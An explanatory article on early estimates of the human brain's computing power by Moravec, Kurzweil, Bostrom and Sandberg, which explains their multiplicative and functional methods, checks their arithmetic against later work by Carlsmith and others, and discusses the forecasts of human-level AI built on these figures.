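# Early estimates of the human brain's computing power: Moravec, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Sandberg

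## What the estimates measure and the two ways to make them

Estimates of the human brain's computing power give the number of basic steps per second that a computer would need to do what a brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an influential one in 1988. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg and the research project AI Impacts added others over the next three decades. Most of these authors wanted the number to forecast when machines would catch up with people. Their estimates differ by factors of a thousand and more, so they are easiest to write as powers of ten. 10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

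### Neurons, spikes and units of speed

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells, and an adult has about 86 billion of them. A neuron receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites, and each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the points where it meets other neurons. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that cross a tiny gap and shift the voltage of the next cell. Modellers usually represent the size of that shift with a single number, the synaptic weight, and much of learning consists of changes in these weights.

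A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The firing rate, the number of spikes a neuron sends per second, is less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, thinks an average between 0.1 and 1 is most plausible, which is lower than many earlier authors assumed. The brain also has slower chemical signals that spread across groups of cells, direct electrical links between neurons, and non-neuronal cells that may take part in processing. Most estimates ignore all of these. Carlsmith (2020) defends the omission in the fuller study behind that summary, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, by arguing that such signals are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes, though the evidence is far from settled.

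The estimates use three units of computing power. Moravec uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program. Kurzweil uses cps, or calculations per second. In his 1999 estimate, a calculation is whatever one connection between neurons does in one cycle. Later authors prefer FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

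The units have no fixed conversion rate. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) compared the MIPS and FLOP/s ratings of many computers and found that the two rise together, but the ratio between them varies at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith treats each calculation in Moravec's estimate as about one FLOP, which is reasonable only because the other uncertainties are so large.

A few machines give a sense of scale. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) puts the original Macintosh of 1984 at half a MIPS, or 500,000 instructions per second. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip that AI developers used widely, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost roughly $1 billion and reached about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. According to an article from the Foresight Institute, a person doing sums with pencil and paper performs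 about one operation every hundred seconds. Estimates for the brain are far higher because they measure its computing power rather than a person's speed at arithmetic.

### From a number to a date

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, states the forecasting argument openly. Take the brain's computing power, take the speed of today's computers, assume that speed keeps doubling at a steady rate, and the year of equality follows:

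years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's requirement ÷ today's speed)

Suppose today's best machine performs 10^12 operations per second and a brain needs 10^15. The machine must become a thousand times faster, which takes about ten doublings. If speed doubles every eighteen months, that will take about fifteen years.

Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, it slips by only 3.3 doublings, or five years, if the brain needs ten times more computing power than the author supposed. Sandberg and Bostrom give the same five years as their reason for not worrying about exact numbers. But a million-fold error moves the date by thirty years, and the doubling time matters as much as the brain figure. Bostrom notes that people have used "Moore's law", the usual name for the trend, for doubling times of one year, eighteen months and two years, and that Gordon Moore's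 original remark was about the density of components on a chip, not speed.

An author must also decide which computer has to reach the target. The fastest supercomputer reaches it many years before a machine that costs $1,000. Moravec chose the cheap machine because he doubted anyone would use a supercomputer for work a person could do.

### The multiplicative estimate

The most common method counts signals. Sandberg and Bostrom call it a "straightforward multiplicative estimate", and it has the form

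operations per second = N × S × f × c

where N is the number of neurons, S the number of synapses per neuron, f the number of signals each synapse carries per second, and c the number of computer operations it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal.

A hypothetical animal has 1,000 neurons, 50 synapses on each, and 4 signals per second at every synapse. If each signal takes one operation, the total is 1,000 × 50 × 4 × 1 = 200,000 operations per second, which a 1984 Macintosh could handle. If each signal takes ten operations, the total is 2 million per second, which would require four Macintoshes.

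Anatomists can roughly count N and S, and physiologists can sample f. The last factor, c, is a judgement about how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. Setting c to 1 assumes that a signal only adds its synaptic weight to a running total in the receiving cell. The estimate then includes no computation for learning or for determining whether the neuron fires. An author who thinks that signals interact in complicated ways within the dendrites will choose a larger c, and Kurzweil used a value as high as 1,000 in one calculation.

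Carlsmith compared nine simple estimates of this type, published between 1989 and 2017, and found that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates and share nearly the same assumptions about method. Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they would all be wrong if counting signals is the wrong way to measure what a brain does.

### The functional estimate

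The alternative starts from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already know how to do with a program. Measure what the program costs to run, then scale up:

operations per second = cost of imitating the piece × (size of the brain ÷ size of the piece)

An imaginary animal has a 50-gram brain, and a half-gram patch of it works out the direction of sounds. A program that does the same job runs at 2 million operations per second. The whole brain weighs 100 times as much as the patch, so scaling by weight gives an estimate of 200 million operations per second, or 200 MIPS. But if the neurons in the patch are so small and tightly packed that it holds a twentieth of all the animal's neurons, scaling by neuron count gives 20 × 2 million, or 40 million. The two estimates differ fivefold because one measures size by weight and the other by number of neurons.

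The method also assumes that the program does the whole job of the tissue, not just the part engineers found useful, and that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per gram or per cell as that tissue does. Both assumptions are hard to check. Carlsmith compares asking what share of the brain's visual areas an image-recognition program replaces to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

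A functional estimate is usually lower than a multiplicative one for the same brain. Bostrom explains that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the background noise. A multiplicative estimate counts every one of those spikes, even though a program only has to produce the result. He therefore treats his own multiplicative figure as something close to an upper bound.

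### Three meanings of "match"

A claim that some number of operations per second would "match" the brain can answer three different questions.

One possible measure is the least computing that would do everything a brain does, by any means. Moravec's definition suggests this measure, since he rates an animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. Neither method can find that minimum, though. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge over a river when you know of only one existing bridge there. You can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but the count doesn't show whether a better design could use only 20,000. Similarly, a successful estimate from the brain shows that a given amount of computing is enough, but not how much less would do.

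Other estimates measure the computing power needed to imitate the brain's parts one by one, as in whole brain emulation, the proposal to build a software model of a particular brain in enough detail that it behaves as the original does. The amount depends on which parts the modeller copies. A model of whole populations of neurons needs relatively little computing power, a model of every neuron and synapse needs far more, and a model of individual molecules needs vastly more than either. Until someone shows which level of detail is enough, these estimates will span a range.

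The remaining question is how much computing it would take to train a system to do what a brain does, as opposed to running it afterward. The two amounts can be very different. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that uses about 10^10 floating-point operations to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. At full speed, a V100 would classify one image in a ten-thousandth of a second and finish the training in a little over a day. Training requires a total number of operations, not a particular speed, so a slow computer can do it by running for longer. Moravec partly anticipated the gap between training and running in 1998. He expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones in the robots, and then to copy the results into each machine.

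The classic forecasts compare the computing power of hardware with the amount needed to run a mind. Even if their figure for the brain is right, the forecast date is when hardware could run suitable software, which someone must still write or train.

### Why a brain has no FLOP/s rating

A V100 has a FLOP/s rating because it contains circuits built for arithmetic, and anyone can count the circuits and how often they operate. A brain has no such circuits, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation. The translation is difficult because a neuron's behaviour depends on exact timing, its chemical surroundings and, in part, chance.

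Counting "operations" instead of FLOPs does not help, because an operation is whatever the analyst decides to treat as basic. Spikes arrive at the brain's synapses perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 times per second. The channels that let charged atoms through cell membranes open and close far more often than that. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed counting protein molecules as processors, which raises the total further, by many orders of magnitude. Each count may be accurate, but an author who prefers one has to argue that copying events at that level, and nothing finer, would preserve what the brain can do.

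The same problem arises with machines that engineers understand completely. A V100 chip delivers 10^14 FLOP/s, but a program that simulated every transistor in it would need far more. Someone who had never seen the design, and who estimated the chip's computing power from what a faithful simulation requires, would rate it much too high. An estimate based on simulating the brain in fine detail may be too high for the same reason.

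Recent writers tend to treat these figures as conventions. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) sets the brain at 10^16 FLOP/s and describes this "brain-equivalent" as a deliberately rough yardstick. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, from the same year, uses Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a tenth as large.

### Memory and communication

Besides arithmetic capacity, a computer can run short of memory or bandwidth. Its processor sits idle if the numbers it needs are not in memory or arrive too slowly.

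Moravec and Bostrom both considered memory and concluded that it would not be the obstacle. Moravec observed that computers had long kept about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total, which fitted his figure for the brain's speed at that ratio. Bostrom argued that a synapse carries about a hundred signals per second but stores only about a byte, so computers would reach the necessary memory before the necessary speed.

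In practice, memory has been a constraint. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. Storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. One second of simulated activity took 50 days. By Carlsmith's figures for the V100, ten of the chips could supply the arithmetic if a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but holding one byte per synapse in their built-in memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them.

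A machine with thousands of chips must move signals between them. Sandberg and Bostrom identify this communication as a major bottleneck in large brain simulations, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that it can limit a simulation even when memory is sufficient. AI Impacts therefore based one of its estimates on communication. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links of a large network, and counted each spike that reaches a synapse as one link followed.

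The main estimates appear below in their original units. The figures for Kurzweil and AI Impacts come from Carlsmith's survey, and the 1988 figure comes from *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's later account of his forecasts.

| Author | Year | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Functional: retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 operations per second |
| Moravec | 1998 | Functional: retina, scaled by volume | 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) |
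| Bostrom | 1998 | Multiplicative | 10^17 operations per second |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Multiplicative | 2 × 10^16 cps |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Functional: hearing and cerebellum | 10^14 to 10^15 cps |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Multiplicative, with 1,000 calculations per signal | 10^19 cps |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Multiplicative, at successive levels of emulation | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s |
| AI Impacts | 2015 | Communication (TEPS), converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s |

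## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec based his functional estimate on counting the finished results of the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He wrote vision programs for robots, so he knew roughly how much computing some of the same work took. His first figure, in 1974, had a cruder basis. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recounts that he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second.

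### The 1998 calculation

A human retina has about 100 million neurons. The book chapter *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) traces the signal's route through them. Light-sensitive cells feed several kinds of intermediate cell, and these feed about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell signals a difference in brightness in one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion). Moravec counts each signal as one detection and assumes that each cell makes ten detections per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames.

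Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a motion in a comparable video image. The retina's work therefore costs

1,000,000 image points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec then takes the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second

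The inputs for the retina are round numbers, and some could be higher. Carlsmith notes that Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions rather than 100. Such changes would multiply the result by three or five, but the scaling factor can change it far more.

### How much rests on the scaling factor

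Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness would occupy 0.05 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain 30,000 times as large. For the brain to be 100,000 times as large, the retina would have to occupy only 0.015 cubic centimetres.

He later scaled from the retina to the brain by weight. In a passage that the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes, he puts the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams and the brain at 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000. This gives 75 million MIPS for the brain, which he rounds up to 100 million. In 2000 he expressed the same conversion as 50,000 MIPS per gram of nervous tissue and called it a "risky extrapolation". The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose figures Carlsmith cites, estimates that the whole retina weighs 0.4 grams, twenty times Moravec's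 figure. With that weight, the ratio falls to 3,750 and the brain estimate to about 4 million MIPS. Part of the gap may arise because Moravec weighed only the processing circuitry.

Scaling by neuron count lowers the figure further. The 1998 paper gives 10^8 neurons for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, so the brain would need 10^12 instructions per second.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 10,000 to get an estimate of 10^13 for the brain. He chose 10,000 as a compromise between the brain's ratio to the retina in neuron count and its ratio in volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Ten years later he used volume alone, which raised the estimate tenfold although his figure for the retina had not changed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* attributes the 1988 estimate to neuron count, but Moravec's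 counts give a ratio of only 1,000.

Carlsmith collected the possible ratios and applied each to Moravec's 10^9 for the retina:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Estimate for the brain (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

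Moravec defended scaling by volume in his replies, published with *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others. Sandberg had objected that the retina and brain differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable, and preferred to count neurons. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but the brain-to-retina ratio is smaller for neurons than for volume, so counting neurons makes the figure too large by that much. Moravec answered that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should maximise computing per unit of volume, not per cell. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

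Moravec assigns 10 instructions per second to a retinal neuron and 1,000 to the average brain neuron, so his estimate requires a brain neuron to do about a hundred times as much computing. The ratio of synapses in the brain to synapses in the retina supports him, but it depends on a count of a billion retinal synapses, and Carlsmith could not trace the origin of that count. If most of the brain's computing happens at synapses, 100,000 is a reasonable factor for scaling from the retina to the brain, and the lower ratios underestimate the brain's computing power.

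The computer scientist Ralph Merkle published a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), a year after *Mind Children*. He allowed 100 additions for each ganglion cell's result, as Moravec had allowed 100 instructions, but assumed 100 results per second instead of ten, which gave 10^10 additions per second for the retina. He assumed the brain has between 10^10 and 10^12 neurons, or 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and so estimated its computing power at 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate, but the two estimates share a method and a key input, and Merkle's range is wide enough to include all of Moravec's figures.

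### A thousand instructions per neuron

Dividing 10^14 instructions per second by 10^11 neurons gives 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. Even Izhikevich's simplified neuron model needs 13 floating-point operations to simulate each millisecond of activity, or 13,000 per second.

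Moravec instead has in mind a program that would imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell. He allots a million instructions per second to the group. His vision programs imitate the retina in this way, since they find edges without representing any cells.

Nobody had similarly efficient programs for the rest of the brain. Bostrom, who used 10^14 as a lower bound, thought they would become possible as neuroscience advanced, but perhaps too late to help build the first human-level AI. If researchers have to build a whole artificial brain before they can learn how to compress a group of neurons, the savings will come after human-level AI. Kurzweil later included the retina figure among his estimates, and it still depended on efficient software.

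### Chess and memory as checks

Moravec offered two pieces of outside support for 100 million MIPS. One came from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed

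200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS

That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and the computer were about equal.

The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec estimates that people doing general-purpose calculation manage less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. By his own figures, that puts the brain's efficiency at arithmetic below one part in 10^14. If efficiency varies that much between tasks, one thirtieth is a guess. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have looked equally plausible.

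The other check compared speed with memory. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and one byte for each of 10^14 synapses gives the brain the same ratio. Sandberg agreed that a byte per synapse fitted experience with neural models. But the ratio only reflected what computer buyers usually chose, and it varied widely in Moravec's own examples. The original Macintosh had a quarter of a megabyte per MIPS, while the last model with the same speed had eight. His 1988 estimate of 10^13 would imply ten megabytes per MIPS for the brain, just above that range.

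Later hardware did not keep to Moravec's ratio of memory to speed. A V100 chip matches his figure for the brain's speed but has only about 1/3,000 of the memory that the ratio would require.

### Work the estimate may leave out

Starting from a whole retina has the advantage that the estimate doesn't require knowing how neurons work. Paul Hughes, another commentator, complained that Moravec ignored microtubules, tiny structural tubes inside cells, and that they might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his comparison began with what the retina achieves, so if microtubules help it find edges, their contribution is already included. He added that this holds "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

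Carlsmith lists several functions that neuroscientists have since found in the retina. Its circuits anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash does not occur, and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. A program that only detects edges and motion does none of this, so 1,000 MIPS must be too low to reproduce everything the retina does.

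The size of the shortfall is harder to judge. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, a retina specialist at Caltech, says that three variables capture most of the retina's adaptation to light and that its ordinary forward processing probably accounts for most of its computing. He also thinks compact models of neurons are enough to predict what the retina sends to the brain.

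Neural networks trained to predict the signals of individual ganglion cells point much higher. Carlsmith worked out the cost of two:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on salamander cells. It needs about 2 × 10^10 floating-point operations to predict one second of output. Most of that cost is the same however many cells the network covers, so the cost per cell falls from about 2 × 10^9 with the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment to 10^7 with 2,500.
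- Batty and colleagues (2017) trained one on primate cells. Carlsmith puts it at about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, assuming that each cell needs its own network.

Moravec estimated 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell. For a retina with a million of these cells, the networks imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Applying Carlsmith's scaling factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith gives these results little weight, with good reason. The networks predict exact trains of spikes, which is harder than reporting edges, and their designers were not trying to minimise computation. The salamander network works on images of 50 by 50 pixels. An image classifier that detects edges and identifies objects in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, ten times a second, needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s. It would be surprising if the retina's extra functions required ten thousand times as much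 computation as the edge and motion detection Moravec counted, although a factor of ten or a hundred is easy to believe.

### Whether the retina is typical

Even a perfect figure for the retina would help estimate the brain's computing power only if the two kinds of tissue work similarly. Moravec stated this assumption in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay for the website Edge, where he wrote that the brain's other neurons seem to work about as diligently as those in the visual system.

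Bostrom argued that any error probably makes the estimate too high. Finding edges is a simple, low-level task, so evolution has presumably optimised the retina more thoroughly than the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles higher thought. The cortex should then contain more neurons that duplicate one another's work and need less computing per neuron. Moravec similarly noted that the retina must be thin enough for light to pass through, which may have forced evolution to pack its computing densely. But he saw that the same constraint might have ruled out better designs, in which case his estimate is too low.

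Carlsmith questions whether the retina does the same kind of work as the rest of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, and it performs one specialised set of tasks. Its cells also have fewer connections, and signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction, whereas circuits in the cortex contain feedback loops. Sandberg made a similar objection in 1998, contrasting the flat retina with the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex. Sandberg's own rough count of signals between groups of cortical neurons gave 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

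Not all of these differences imply a higher estimate. Meister sees nothing simplistic about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types and intricate small circuits, and he is sympathetic to scaling up from it to obtain an upper limit. The most serious gap is learning. Bostrom's argument about duplication concerns how efficiently two tissues process signals, but a brain also rewires itself, and an estimate based on edge detection does not account for that. Moravec's 10^14 is more credible as the computing power needed to run a trained system than as the computing power needed for everything a brain does. It falls towards the lower end of Carlsmith's overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

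### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec predicted that machines with 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s and reach homes before 2030. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he rated the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS. To reach 100 million MIPS, they had to become a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. They would reach that speed in 2017 if it doubled every year, as he observed in the 1990s, or in 2027 if it doubled every eighteen months, as in the 1980s.

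Moravec's forecast date had barely changed since *Mind Children*, which predicted 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he required ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but the cost of computing had fallen fast enough in between to offset the stricter requirement.

In 2020 a V100 met the speed target but cost about ten times the target price. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 1.1 × 10^14 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in neural networks. Shops often charge more than the list price, and the card needs a computer to run in, so a complete machine in 2026 is likely to cost closer to $2,000. Moravec was right about speed and price to within a factor of a few, with three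 years of the decade left.

That verdict depends on graphics chips and on counting an instruction as equal to a floating-point operation. Moravec measured MIPS with suites of ordinary programs, but a graphics chip reaches its rated speed only on work that divides into many similar calculations. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer, had objected in 1998 that the cheap machine need not be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes helped, and mentioned graphics. He thought the advantage might be fleeting, but it lasted.

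Progress also slowed after 2012. *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, which repeats the retina calculation, puts a GeForce GTX 680, a gaming card from that year, at 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Speed doubled about fifteen times in the fifteen years from the 100 MIPS of 1997 to that card, as Moravec expected. The next four doublings, to the 32-bit speed of the RTX 5080, took almost thirteen years.

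The forecast is far from coming true for memory. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, and storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain would take 100,000 gigabytes.

### Whether hardware sets the pace

Moravec thought intelligent machines would soon follow adequate hardware, because computing power had been the main limit on AI. His evidence was what he called the long stall. From 1960 to 1990 computers became vastly cheaper, but AI budgets per project shrank just as quickly, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, and progress was poor. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Computer chess, whose programmers had always had access to the fastest machines, improved steadily throughout.

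The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power determines how fast AI advances, we shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He also suspected that the sample was biased, since many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems obviously needed fast machines. They worked on problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and faster hardware might not help much with those.

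Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge. To answer the question about dismissals, he built a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when the workstations reached 100 million MIPS. If the same budget paid for ten researchers with supercomputers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials the work needed or how their number depended on researchers and machines. Unless adding workers had some drawback, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Moravec fell back on the much narrower claim that computing power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

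In 2000 Moravec expected that the first broadly capable "universal robots" might appear by 2010. They would be as big as people, do almost any simple chore and have 5,000 MIPS of computing power. By his own estimate, personal computers had that much power by 2008. In the passage the Foresight Institute quotes, he equates them with about a tenth of a gram of brain, which is 5,000 MIPS at his conversion rate. No universal robots were on sale in 2010, so computing power, though necessary, was not enough.

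Moravec's forecast also leaves out the cost of training. Carlsmith objects that hardware able to run a human-level system may not be enough to train one. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training. Suppose a system takes 10^26 operations to train, roughly the scale of the largest AI models of recent years. A machine that performs 10^14 operations per second would need

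10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years

to complete that many. Even on the factory computers that Moravec expected, 1,000 times as fast, the job would take 32 years, and finishing it in three months would require about 130,000 of his brain-equivalent machines.

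## Kurzweil's and Bostrom's products of neurons, synapses and signals

Kurzweil and Bostrom based their estimates on the number of signals in the brain, rather than on the computing needed to imitate a piece of its tissue. Their results were 200 and 1,000 times Moravec's 10^14, respectively. Most of the difference comes from the number of signals they assumed a synapse handles. Kurzweil assumed 200 per second and Bostrom assumed 100, but measurements suggest an average of about one.

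### Kurzweil's figures from 1999 to 2024

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which Carlsmith quotes, gives each neuron an average of 1,000 connections and lets every connection compute 200 times per second:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 cps

People often credit this product to Kurzweil's better-known later book. But Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, reached a similar number by a different route. He collected three functional estimates:

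- **Retina.** Moravec's calculation, scaled by weight, gives 10^14.
- **Hearing.** Lloyd Watts, who builds working models of the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 cps. Kurzweil put the regions responsible at 0.1 percent or more of the brain's neurons and multiplied by 1,000, which gives 10^14.
- **Cerebellum.** A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in this region, which coordinates movement, needed about 10^8 cps. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for 10^11 neurons.

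Kurzweil then adopted 10^16 as a more conservative figure, because researchers had only begun to work out how brain regions function. The 10^16 in the 2005 book is therefore a rounded-up functional estimate, and it is close to the 1999 product either by coincidence or for convenience.

Kurzweil argued that the agreement among the three estimates supports the method, but he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by neuron count. Scaling Moravec's retina estimate by neuron count gives only 10^12, and the three results then differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The share of the brain used for hearing is also uncertain. Kurzweil counts regions of the auditory cortex, but elsewhere in the book he describes chickens whose brain-stem neurons detect the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears. The cerebellum is a better base for scaling in one respect, since it holds more than half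 of the brain's neurons. But most of those are tiny cells with about four inputs each, and a cortical neuron with thousands of inputs may need much more computing.

The 2005 book does use a product, but to estimate the computing power needed to copy a particular person's mind. Kurzweil thought this might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 signals per second, based on a reset time of five milliseconds, and rounded the result to 10^16 signals per second. He then allowed about 1,000 calculations per signal for the interactions in the dendrites, based on simulations of single neurons. This gave 10^19 cps, which he treated as an upper bound.

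Kurzweil's later estimates were lower. In 2012 he divided the cortex into 300 million "pattern recognizers", each needing 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles per second, for a total of about 10^14 calculations per second. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of Kurzweil's most recent book, reports that he now uses 10^14 for the whole brain and says that even if this proves too low, enough computing power will arrive soon afterwards.

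### Bostrom's bits

Bostrom gave each neuron 5,000 synapses and added a factor for the information in each signal:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom wrote the result as 10^17 operations per second. But a bit measures the information in a signal, while an operation is a step a computer performs on that information. A computer can add a five-bit number in one operation, just as it can a one-bit number, so multiplying by five bits per signal is hard to justify. Without that factor, the product is 5 × 10^16.

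The nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas made the opposite conversion in a 1996 estimate that Carlsmith quotes. Freitas counted 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, because supercomputers handled 64 bits in one operation, which left roughly 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom multiplied by five instead, so their estimates would differ by a factor of 320 even if they agreed about the brain itself. Five bits is a reasonable guess at the precision needed. Carlsmith cites a measurement suggesting that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and he thinks 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

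Bostrom thought that the true value might be far below 10^17, partly because of redundancy among neurons. He also argued that neuroscientists' models contain more detail than an AI needs. Neuroscientists can use unlimited computing on one neuron because they want to reproduce its chemistry, whereas an AI needs only the features of the neuron's response that affect how the network performs. He bet that simple standard elements could replace neurons. He wrote that advanced optimisation might eventually reduce the requirement below his lower bound, Moravec's 10^14, but that the first human-level AI would probably need at least that much.

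A postscript from 2005 introduced a much higher figure. The Blue Brain project, a collaboration between IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, planned to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a computer that performed 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain, but his own neuron count gives ten times as much:

22.8 × 10^12 × (10^11 ÷ 10^4) = 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s

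Bostrom may have reached 2 × 10^19 by scaling from 10^8 synapses in the simulation to 10^14 in the brain, but his original paper uses 5 × 10^14 for the brain. With the corrected figure, simulation at Blue Brain's level of detail requires about 2,000 times his estimate of 10^17, rather than the hundred times he stated.

### Measured neurons, synapses and firing rates

The neuron count of 10^11 is only slightly too high. Carlsmith cites a 2009 study that found 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion.

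Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Kurzweil's 1,000 is at the bottom of that range and Bostrom's 5,000 is near the middle.

The firing rates in these estimates are far too high. Some neurons can fire more than 300 times per second in short bursts, but recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these recordings may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

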